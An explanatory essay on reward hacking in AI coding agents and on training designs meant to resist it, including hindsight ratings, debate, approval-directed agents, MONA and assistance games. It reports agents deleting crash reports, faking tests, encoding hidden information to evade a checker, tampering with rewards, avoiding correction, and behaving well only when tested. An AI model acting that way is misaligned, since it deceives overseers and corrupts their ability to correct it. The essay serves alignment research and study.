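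Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than faking test results. For example, one agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The confidence intervals are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between the best models may be due to chance. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance, and it suggests that training models to complete tasks does not inevitably make them cheat often.

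A low rate of cheating may not last when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. A company that lets other agents read rejected work may therefore help the cheating spread.

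It is not always obvious what counts as cheating. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains how the company, which also trains Composer on live users' reactions, makes artificial coding tasks. An agent removes a feature from a working program, Composer has to rebuild the feature, and the program's tests determine the reward. As Composer improved, it found ways to recover what the agent had deleted. In one task, it worked out the format of a leftover Python cache file and used the file to find a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-oriented form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

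Neither trick misled a programmer, and the rebuilt features may have worked perfectly. The tricks spoiled the exercise because Cursor wanted the model to practise writing the features. At work, a programmer who had lost a file might be delighted with an AI that recovered it from a cache. Whether the trick is acceptable depends on why someone set the task, and a test of the finished program doesn't measure that. Cursor caught both cases with AI tools that monitor training, but doesn't give a rate.

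### Learning what good code is from examples

Instead of writing tests, the designers could label many programs as good or bad and have the AI work out the rule. Abram Demski considers this approach in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, using bridges as the example.

In the simplest version, the AI learns to recognise bridge-building from its camera footage. If its goal is to trigger the recogniser, it can play a video of a bridge in front of the camera. The designers can add examples with a television in front of the camera and label them as failures, but they would have to anticipate every such trick while the AI keeps getting cleverer.

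In a better design, the AI first builds a model of the physical world, aiming only to predict accurately. It then learns which states of that world count as building a bridge. The AI now rejects the video for the right reason, since its model contains a television and no bridge. If the AI later revises its model, it can relearn which states count from the original examples.

Even so, the AI can learn the wrong rule. The people who label the examples are part of the physical world, so the AI's model can include them. The AI could then learn that a situation counts as building a bridge if people labelled it that way for this system. That rule fits every label, including any mistaken ones, so the intended rule can never fit them better.

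The same thing can happen with code. If reviewers label 1,000 programs and get 30 wrong, the intended rule agrees with 970 labels and the rule "whatever the reviewers marked as good" agrees with all 1,000. A learner that favours simple rules might still choose the intended one, but only if it is simple enough to make up for the errors. A standard way to compare the two is to count the bits needed to state the rule and then to record its exceptions. Recording which 3% of the labels are exceptions takes about

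$$1000 \times \left(-0.03\log_2 0.03 - 0.97\log_2 0.97\right) \approx 194 \text{ bits}$$

The intended rule is therefore preferred only if it takes at least 194 fewer bits to state than the other rule. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the two rules fit equally well, and the choice depends only on which is simpler.

More negative examples cannot solve this. To rule out "whatever the reviewers marked as good", the designers would need a program that the reviewers marked as both good and bad. An AI that has learned this rule has a reason to get its work marked as good by any available means, so its actions can again affect its score through the reviewers.

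Demski proposes asking people about imagined situations, including some in which nobody labels anything. They might consider a payroll program on a remote island that pays everyone correctly, although no one has ever reviewed it. They might also consider one that underpays half the staff, although its reviewers marked it as good. If people call the island program good and the other bad, "whatever the reviewers marked as good" gives the wrong answer both times.

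Demski is unsure exactly how this should work and points out a serious obstacle. The AI would have to describe situations from its own model of the world in terms that people can understand, and its concepts may be nothing like theirs. Another difficulty is that people's answers are also labels. A rule such as "whatever people approve of when someone describes it to them" would fit every answer, and an AI that followed it could gain by slanting its descriptions.

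One proposal on Arbital is to train an AI to avoid fakes in general. The designers would expand what the AI can do in stages, each adding an easier way to get the reward without producing an apricot. They would first mark the fakes with an extra signal, then switch it off and see whether the AI avoided new, unmarked kinds of fake. Yudkowsky comments that the AI might learn only to avoid interfering with its own reward, not to care about apricots. If somebody else tampered with the button, it might stop producing real apricots.

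### What users notice and models miss

Tests and AI judges cannot simply replace people's reactions, because users know things that models do not. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to hard questions, including some about software. One type of error left out an essential detail. For example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts would lose the condition limiting it to those accounts, and so delete them all. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without simulated user feedback. The researchers repeated the comparison using real users' complaints from chatbot conversations.

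| Answers being improved | Model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

A stronger AI judge often failed to recognise the improvement. It preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases where the larger model had fixed a planted error only with the help of feedback, and in 34% of cases involving real complaints. The second figure is less reliable because a model also decided which problems had been fixed, and a human checker often disagreed with it.

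An AI judge would thus have missed many of the faults that users pointed out. But the benefit came from the content of the complaints, which a satisfaction score leaves out. The AI has something specific to correct when a programmer writes that the payroll report omits part-time staff, but not when the programmer only gives a rating of 4 out of 10.

### Ratings given once the results are in

People can judge an AI's work better when they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to help customers, played by a language model, choose between three products. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In Liang and colleagues' method, the customer rates the chatbot after a separate model simulates the consequences of the customer's decision, such as whether the television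 they bought has the resolution they needed.

The difference can be put in two formulas. Let *z* be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and *U*(*s*, *z*) the benefit they can expect if the world is in state *s* and they act on *z*:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\left[U(s, z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\left[U(s, z)\right]$$

Here *b*(*z*) is what the customer believes about the world, and *W* is what the separate model predicts without seeing the conversation. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the lie changes *b* and so raises $V_{\text{now}}$. It doesn't change *W*, so it affects $V_{\text{later}}$ only by leading the customer to buy the wrong television, which lowers $V_{\text{later}}$. The simulation doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, as long as the chatbot can't influence its errors.

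Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two kinds of chatbot. They measured "true utility" separately from the ratings. It was −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise between 0 and 1 depending on whether they could have paid less.

| Average result | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
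| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have found almost nothing to choose between the two chatbots.

Delaying programmers' ratings exposes only the faults that appear before they rate the code. A crash in the payroll program will show up on the next payday, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have found out if the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product. If programmers rate real outcomes instead of simulated ones, the AI can also get better ratings by hiding bad outcomes for longer.

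Hindsight doesn't protect people's standards either. Liang and colleagues assume that the customer's preferences stay fixed and that only beliefs can go wrong. But a programmer who has got used to pages that take four seconds to load will look back on a year of them and still give a good rating.

### Critics and debates

AI can also help reviewers find faults. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues, who trained AI critics to comment on code written by other models. The critics caught more bugs than people working alone, and on code with naturally occurring errors, their comments were preferred to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, though a person working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone.

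In the payroll example, a critic that points out half the hidden crashes the programmers would have missed raises the chance of discovery from 15% to 57.5%, well above the break-even point of 20%. But if it also invents faults in honest repairs, so that their score falls from 7.4 to 6, the break-even point rises to 37.5%. A critic that gave many false alarms and found few real faults could therefore make hiding crashes more attractive than before.

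Critics also lack information that nobody has written down. For example, a critic with no information that a firm pays double on Sundays has no basis for flagging code that pays the normal rate. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments, each with five Python functions and one planted bug per function. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. When finding the bug required knowledge of a particular business, AI reviewers without a specification caught it anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the function and the model.

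The reviewer must also check what the critic says. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI propose and defend a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle. In some runs, a critic based on the same model argued for or against the solution. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions, so training on these verdicts would reward bad code less often.

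In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked much less for itself after the critic gave an opinion. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found no measurable benefit from further rounds of argument after a single critique, so leaving those rounds out would make the method cheaper to use.

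Debate between two AIs can help people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. Their experiments collected 507 human judgements. Judges chose between two answers before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after). Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3%. Still, 57.6% is not much better than guessing, and weaker AI judges mostly gained little or nothing from debates.

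These experiments used models that had not been trained to win over the judge, which is what a maximiser would try to do. Debate still scores models by the judge's opinion. Each debater is supposed to expose the other's tricks, but this fails if some falsehood is both persuasive and hard to refute. Carro and colleagues cite two training studies. In one, debaters learned to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses, although accuracy on mathematical problems also rose. In the other, training by debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's ratings.

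### Measures kept out of training

The designers can keep a separate measure that never affects the AI's training, whatever they reward. For example, an accountant could recalculate 100 randomly chosen payslips each month and report the errors only to management. If the programmers' satisfaction rose for a year while the number of errors stayed the same, management would know that something other than better payroll code was pleasing them. Liang and colleagues exposed the ordinary chatbot in the same way, by measuring true utility. A separate measure is especially useful when a model is also getting better at its task, since IBM Research found that real improvement can hide an increase in cheating.

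The measure has to stay out of the training data. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that leading models could reproduce the solutions from memory. Cursor therefore tests its models on tasks from its own engineers' work, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private.

Keeping the measure secret is not enough if the company uses it to choose between models. The company might train 20 equally good versions of its payroll AI and release the one with the best result in the accountant's check. If chance makes the results vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will look about 3.7 points better than average without being any better. Choosing this way can also favour a version that has learned to avoid the errors the accountant looks for, even though the accountant's findings are never part of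 its reward.

Measures of cheating are also incomplete. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to search records of what models did, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, instead plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This avoids relying on a fallible monitor, but the program checks only for use of the planted loopholes.

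A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In another of IBM Research's experiments, models learned to follow safety rules when a request looked like a test and to break them when it looked like ordinary use, relying on clues such as writing style. The accountant should therefore pick payslips from the normal monthly run, after the AI has finished with them, so that nothing shows in advance which ones will be checked.

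## Having the programmers judge actions before they are taken

Customers can rate a chatbot later, once they know the results, but other researchers have proposed having people judge an AI's actions before it takes them. If an AI rewired its programmers' brains to make them love a program, they would be delighted afterwards, but they would be appalled if someone described the plan to them today. An AI that maximises satisfaction is guided by the later delight, because its score depends on how the programmers feel once it has finished. Under these proposals, the programmers' current opinion of the plan would count instead.

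### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The idea is easiest to see when the evaluator is software. Suppose a file on the company's server holds the AI's reward function, which gives a point for each correct payslip, and the AI can edit the file. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into this problem, in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves. His solution was to judge possible futures with the present reward function, which is also the solution to Demski's easy problem of wireheading.

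Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time *t*, $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time, and $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ the resulting reward. For an agent choosing at time *k*, with *m* as the last step, the design replaces the sum on the left with the sum on the right:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

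The AI's next action can change $\Theta_t$ at every later time, but it comes too late to change $\Theta_k$. If the AI edits the file so that every payslip earns a point, the sum on the left reaches its maximum. The sum on the right gains nothing, because the unedited function still scores the payslips and detects the incorrect ones. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls systems that assess plans in this way "observation-utility agents".

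Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds shows what the change does to an agent's behaviour. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out favouring rocks, and the agent can either use certain squares to tamper with it or visit the user, who corrects it. The reward per step in each case is as follows:

| In the goal area | Initial function | After tampering | After the user's correction |
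|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A standard agent tampers to get the 2. An agent that optimises its current reward function, and has not yet met the user, uses only the first column of numbers. In that column, one of each is worth 0 and a rock alone is worth 1, so the agent has no reason to use the squares that change the function.

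Whether the agent avoids the user depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. After a correction, it would take the rocks out again and push in diamonds. An agent that foresees this reversal predicts that meeting the user leads to an outcome worth −1 by its present function. It therefore avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, which protects a goal that its designers got wrong. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that ignores the reversal and plans as if it would always pursue rocks. For this agent, meeting the user makes no difference to the outcome it predicts. It has no reason to seek the correction, but it crosses the user's square if that is the shortest way to the rocks, and from then on it collects diamonds.

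Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the current function. If the programmers can read the function and relax when it looks harmless, the first assumption fails, and the AI may rewrite the function to gain their trust. The result for the agent that foresees its reversal also requires that the function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

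Designers who mainly fear accidental damage to the reward function might prefer the agent that protects it, while those who expect to change their minds would want the one that ignores future changes. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a common algorithm, may produce the second kind without special effort. Either kind can still make the next goal unreachable. For example, if the programmers ask for a faster payroll program on Monday and a more accurate one on Tuesday, the AI may already have deleted the old version, which was slow but always right.

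None of this solves the hard problem of wireheading, in which the function is the programmers' satisfaction. To solve that, the programmers would have to judge the plans themselves instead of leaving it to the function.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a design of this kind in 2014. An approval-directed agent considers each action open to it, estimates how highly an overseer would rate that action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate:

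$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{the overseer's rating of } a\right]$$

A satisfaction maximiser predicts how pleased the programmers will be after it has acted, while an approval-directed agent predicts how they would rate the action itself if asked about it. In the payroll example, deleting the crash reports had an expected score of 9 − 8*p*, where *p* was the chance that the programmers would notice. Suppose they would rate the deletion 1 out of 10 and honest repairs 8. The approval-directed agent does the repairs, even if it could hide the deletion perfectly, because *p* is no longer part of the calculation.

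The overseer doesn't have to review every action. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* describes an AI that usually acts without human involvement but sends a small fraction of its proposed actions to the overseer first. It chooses every action by how much the overseer would approve if asked to review it.

The programmers' ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be, or the programmers have to judge each action by what the AI knew when it chose. Christiano's example is a car approaching a bridge that might collapse, but the same point applies to an AI updating a payroll database. The AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the update will wipe the database, and it believes that the programmers know whether this will happen. If they always rate the best action 1 and every other action 0, the update has an expected rating of 0.99 and a trial run on a copy has 0.01, so the AI installs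 the update. If they would instead rate a wiped database at −1,000 and a trial run at 0.9, the update's expected rating is about −9, so the AI does the trial run.

Christiano expects this design to fail less badly than one that pursues a goal. If the overseer is bored and rates actions carelessly, the AI does careless work, but it doesn't try to keep the overseer bored. The overseer can also approve of changes to the AI's design, or of a better overseer. The drawback is that the AI takes only actions that look good to both it and the overseer, so it passes up good actions whose merits the overseer can't see.

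### Actions that look better than they are

To rate an action, a programmer has to read a description of it, and the AI can influence the programmer through that description. Suppose the AI proposes a 900-line change entitled "Tidy up logging" that also switches off the crash alerts. A programmer who skims it might rate it 8.5, higher than the 8 for honest repairs, and an approval-directed agent would then choose it.

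Christiano's *In defense of maximization* raises the worry that the best-rated action may be "optimized to be misunderstood by the overseer", or that the most persuasive case for an action may work by exploiting human weaknesses. In an extreme case, just opening the proposal could let the AI take over the overseer's computer and control the ratings.

Christiano has four replies. First, the overseer rates actions rather than their consequences, which leaves the AI fewer ways to go wrong than if it could search through every possible outcome. Second, the overseer can use other AI systems of similar ability to help judge a proposal, for example by having two of them argue for rival proposals. Third, before judging anything, the overseer can use slightly weaker systems to look for flaws in the rating process, which is especially important for flaws that would do irreversible damage. Fourth, the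 AI's thinking might also be approval-directed, so that it takes each step of reasoning because the overseer would approve of that step, and the overseer would not approve of a search for ways to fool them.

The last reply would remove the cause of the danger, but it requires people to judge steps of reasoning they may be unable to read. Christiano regards this as the biggest open question and says he is still somewhat uneasy about a system that uses its ingenuity to exploit its users. How much other AI systems can help depends on how well they find faults, which varied widely in the experiments on critics and debate.

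Turner, who doubts that training on reward makes a system want reward, argued in 2022 that designers should not build this kind of AI. Turner objected to any design in which one part, the actor, proposes plans and is meant to care only about the marks another part, the grader, gives them. Such an actor will look for mistakes in the grader's judgement, because a plan that exploits a mistake gets higher marks than an honest one. The designers then have to spend effort defending the grader against a search they built.

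Turner compares two imaginary children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other about working hard. Both make plans and can be wrong, but only the first gains by thinking of something that would fool his mother. A critic pointed out that the second child might also do something disastrous, such as asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent. Turner accepted this, but replied that the child would have made that mistake without looking for one.

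Searching through more actions also makes the problem worse because the top-rated action is likely to be one that was overrated. If the programmers' ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of half a point, the top-rated of ten equally good actions will look about 0.8 points better than it is, and the top-rated of a million about 2.4 points better. Turner therefore treats approval-directed agents as a milder case, since they search through single actions rather than whole plans. An AI that picks one of ten commands at each of twenty steps has only ten actions to rate at a time, but there are 10²⁰ possible plans. Turner would expect little trouble with so few commands, but serious trouble if an action could be three paragraphs of English, and code changes are usually longer than that.

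Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent. The alternative is an AI that cares about good code directly, like the second child. But designers would need a way to make it care about that, and both tests and labelled examples can teach it something else. Turner's objection applies only to agents that are meant to want high ratings, so it does not rule out using people's ratings to train an agent, as the next method does.

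### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps to work. An example is the payroll AI's plan to take over the server's records before it starts hiding crashes.

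Ordinary reinforcement learning makes such plans profitable because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. In state $s_i$, it favours the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

where *T* is the last step and γ is a number, at most 1, that can make later rewards count for less. MONA drops the sum and favours the action with the highest value of

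$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. To train a neural network this way, the researchers record its attempts at a task, split each record into single steps, add the approval $r^A$ to each step's reward, and adjust the network by a standard method.

Under ordinary training, high ratings in week forty would reinforce the AI's decision to take over the server's records in week three. With MONA, only the overseer's opinion in week three counts. The overseer can discourage the plot without detecting it, simply by seeing no particular benefit in the AI maintaining the records and so rating some other action higher. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that an agent's foresight comes from a person's forecast under MONA, whereas in ordinary training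 it comes from the optimisation, which can find strategies nobody understands.

In a causal influence diagram of the method, no path runs from the present action through later states or rewards to the quantity the agent maximises. But a path still runs from the action to the overseer's present approval, so the agent has a reason to make the overseer think well of what it is doing now.

### What happened in the three tests

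In the first experiment, a small version of Google's Gemini 1.5 wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed language model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. The reward for the code depended mainly on how many of Gemini's tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

An invented example shows why ordinary training goes wrong here. Suppose careful tests get a rating of 1 and trivial ones 0.9, and the model's code passes 70% of the careful tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training multiplies the rating by 0.1 and adds the pass rate. Careful tests total 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and trivial ones 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, so training reinforces the trivial tests. When MONA adjusts the test-writing step, it leaves out the pass rate and compares only 0.1 with 0.09, so it reinforces the careful tests.

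Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern across ten runs of each method. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model would answer a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, with a list that was already in order, and code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called the standard sorting function. The ordinary model earned more reward, but the MONA model did better on tests that neither had seen.

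In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the researchers, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests are correct, so a rater that judged only correctness would give them full marks and MONA would not discourage them. Lindner answered that MONA would not encourage them either, and that the model did not start out writing them. He thought the rater had probably also favoured more thorough tests, although it was not instructed to. The researchers never tried a rater that judged correctness alone. MONA's success in this test may therefore be partly due to the rater's preference for thorough tests and the model's initial tendency not to write trivial ones.

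The second test used invented loan applications, in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer and income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The model first had to summarise an application without mentioning nationality, and a second model penalised any hint of it in the summary. The first model then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. With ordinary training, it learned to score almost perfectly by encoding nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances neutrally and an English teacher's identical finances with worry. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The model trained with MONA got about 70% right, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

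The ordinary model's summaries may not have been an attempt to evade the checker, though they look like one. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality because of a sign error, and it still conveyed nationality only through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training. The code it developed was useful for the later decision whether or not anyone was checking.

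The third test was a small grid on which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per game, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of games. The agent trained with MONA never used it and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the trick. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive for the trick rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering it.

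### What MONA leaves open

A single misleading message to the programmers is a one-step trick, so MONA does nothing to prevent it. Lindner told Filan that RLHF, as developers usually practise it, is already a form of MONA, because it rewards one response at a time. Flattery grew under that kind of training. In the coding test, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and the researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. They argue that one-step tricks are easier to spot and less dangerous than plans that take many steps. This is plausible, but a false speed report could still mislead a programmer.

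Designers can shorten each step so that less can go wrong within it. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for an hour and then judging whether its approach is sensible, rather than letting it work for a day and judging the result. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not do irreversible harm.

The overseers also have to base their approval on a prediction of an action's results, before seeing them. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on actual results. They had an unchanging copy of the model finish the loan decision, then rewarded the summary based on the outcome, and the trained model went back to conveying nationality through tone. This finding conflicts with Liang and colleagues' use of hindsight ratings. Knowing the outcome lets raters catch false claims, but rewarding outcomes also rewards any hidden strategy that makes outcomes look good. Farquhar and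 colleagues prefer to keep outcomes out of the approval and to deal with one-step deception by giving overseers better help.

Overseers who judge an action before it is taken can still reward it for the outcome they predict. Filan raised Richard Ngo's 2020 objection to short-sighted training, that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. Suppose the payroll AI asks to take over the server's records. An overseer who foresees nothing special gives the request an ordinary rating, and one who foresees the whole plot rejects it. But an overseer who correctly predicts that reported crashes will fall by half, without seeing why, might rate it highly. Lindner thought this unlikely in a person working through the consequences, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market, where traders profit by forecasting the result and needn't care how it comes about.

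MONA also limits how well an AI can perform. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that it would be hard or impossible for an AI trained with MONA to learn such a move, because human overseers would not have seen its value in advance. Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure, since commentators took the move seriously once they saw it on the board. People can often recognise a good move that they would not have found.

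To put this point mathematically, suppose the approval for each action is the total reward an expert could expect to collect by taking over immediately afterwards. MONA then chooses the action that would be best in each situation if the expert did the rest. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting agent earns at least as much as the expert, because improving the choice at each step cannot lower the total. It may still earn far less than an agent that plans the whole game for itself. The researchers wrote in 2025 that current systems probably did not need MONA, and Lindner said they had hoped for more realistic demonstrations than they managed.

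### A stand-in for the programmers

Demski questioned whether approval-directed agents can compete with systems that plan ahead, and whether anyone can trust a learned model of the overseer's judgement. An agent that takes one action a second takes 86,400 a day. If a programmer needed two minutes to judge each one, checking a day's actions would take 360 eight-hour days. The AI therefore has to rely on a model of what the programmers would say, which can be wrong about actions they never examined. An AI that looks for the highest rating is likely to choose an action that the model rates wrongly.

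Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera test with a learned version. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the trick. The difference between the two was used as the approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

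The absence of cheating is not reassuring, because an agent that can hardly do anything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version only once. With more training, the agents might have learned the task or learned to exploit mistakes in the approval they received. Heath's result does show that the original result depended heavily on perfect approval.

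The second problem is that the programmers may not understand a proposed action well enough to judge it, and even a perfect model of them would judge no better than they do. Suppose the AI proposes a faster way for payroll processes to share memory, and nobody on the team can follow it. The team can either reject it and lose the faster program, or approve it on trust and lose the protection that judging in advance was supposed to give them. The AI could explain the proposal, but Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent argue for its actions can make one-step deception more likely.

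Judging actions in advance also protects only the programmers' present standards. An agent trained with MONA has no incentive to lower those standards for next year. But if the programmers get used to slow pages as a side effect of its work, they will judge its actions next year by that lower standard.

### Pride in honesty

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the human brain, argued in March 2026 that people already do something like this. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty, and has come to take pride in being honest himself. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked, but when Alex considers it, he imagines Hugh being disgusted, so the plan feels bad and he drops it. In Byrnes's account, the imagined Hugh judges the plan before Alex carries it out, as the programmers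 would in Christiano's design. Byrnes suggests that the feeling of pride comes from an innate reward in the brain, though this has not been established.

If Byrnes is right, a capable mind can want someone's approval and still refuse to get it by deception. That would be some evidence against the view that an intelligent agent will always get around such a judge, although people do sometimes deceive those they admire. Human limitations may also be part of why this works in people, and a more intelligent AI might be better at persuading its imagined overseer that a lie was justified.

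The comparison also suggests that an overseer can judge part of a proposal without understanding all of it. A physicist may be guided by the imagined approval of a grandparent who knew no physics, because the grandparent's opinion concerns the physicist's honesty and not the equations. In the same way, programmers who can't follow a proposal about shared memory can still say that they don't want the AI to hide its crashes. Someone or something else would still have to judge the proposal's technical merits. One reader of Byrnes's argument also objected that nothing corrects an imagined judge whose opinions drift away from what is good. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's later methods for building approval-directed agents would work for very powerful AI, and does not yet have an alternative.

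## Treating approval as evidence of what the programmers want

An approval-directed agent still tries to get a high rating, although the programmers give it before the action instead of afterwards. Some researchers would rather give the AI the goal of providing whatever the programmers really want from the code. The AI would not know at first what that is, and it would use their approval only as evidence of it. It would have no reason to fake that approval, because doing so would not help it learn what they want.

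The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that when people press a button to reward a machine, the machine should treat the press as evidence, possibly noisy, about what they prefer. Standard reinforcement learning treats the press as the reward itself, so a machine can do best by changing the people until they press the button all the time. If the press is evidence instead, the machine can only lose by interfering with its source, because it will know less about what to do. It also gains nothing by changing the people, provided its goal is to serve the preferences they started with. However, an AI with that goal may hold people back from changing their minds.

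### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a mathematical game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ, which represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each value it might have. Both players try to maximise

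$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^{H}_t, a^{R}_t; \theta)\right]$$

where *s* is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and γ can make later rewards count for less. The formula contains no rating. What the programmers say matters to the AI because it changes the AI's estimate of θ. The programmers "know" θ only in a weak sense: they act as if they knew it, but they may be unable to write it down.

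Since both players want the same thing, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth 0.52 each to the person, and staples, worth 0.48. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot might take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, a robot that expects to be taught makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

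Programmers might likewise praise a small speed improvement more warmly than it deserves because they want the AI to make more such improvements. An AI that took the praise as an exact measure of their satisfaction would misunderstand it.

### Why flattery teaches the AI nothing

Suppose the programmers want either speed or reliability from the payroll program, and the AI considers the two equally likely. It rushes out a faster release with little testing. Programmers who want speed would honestly praise this release with probability 0.9, and programmers who want reliability with probability 0.2. If they praise it, Bayes' rule gives

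$$P(\text{speed} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 0.82$$

If they don't, the probability that they want speed falls to about 0.11.

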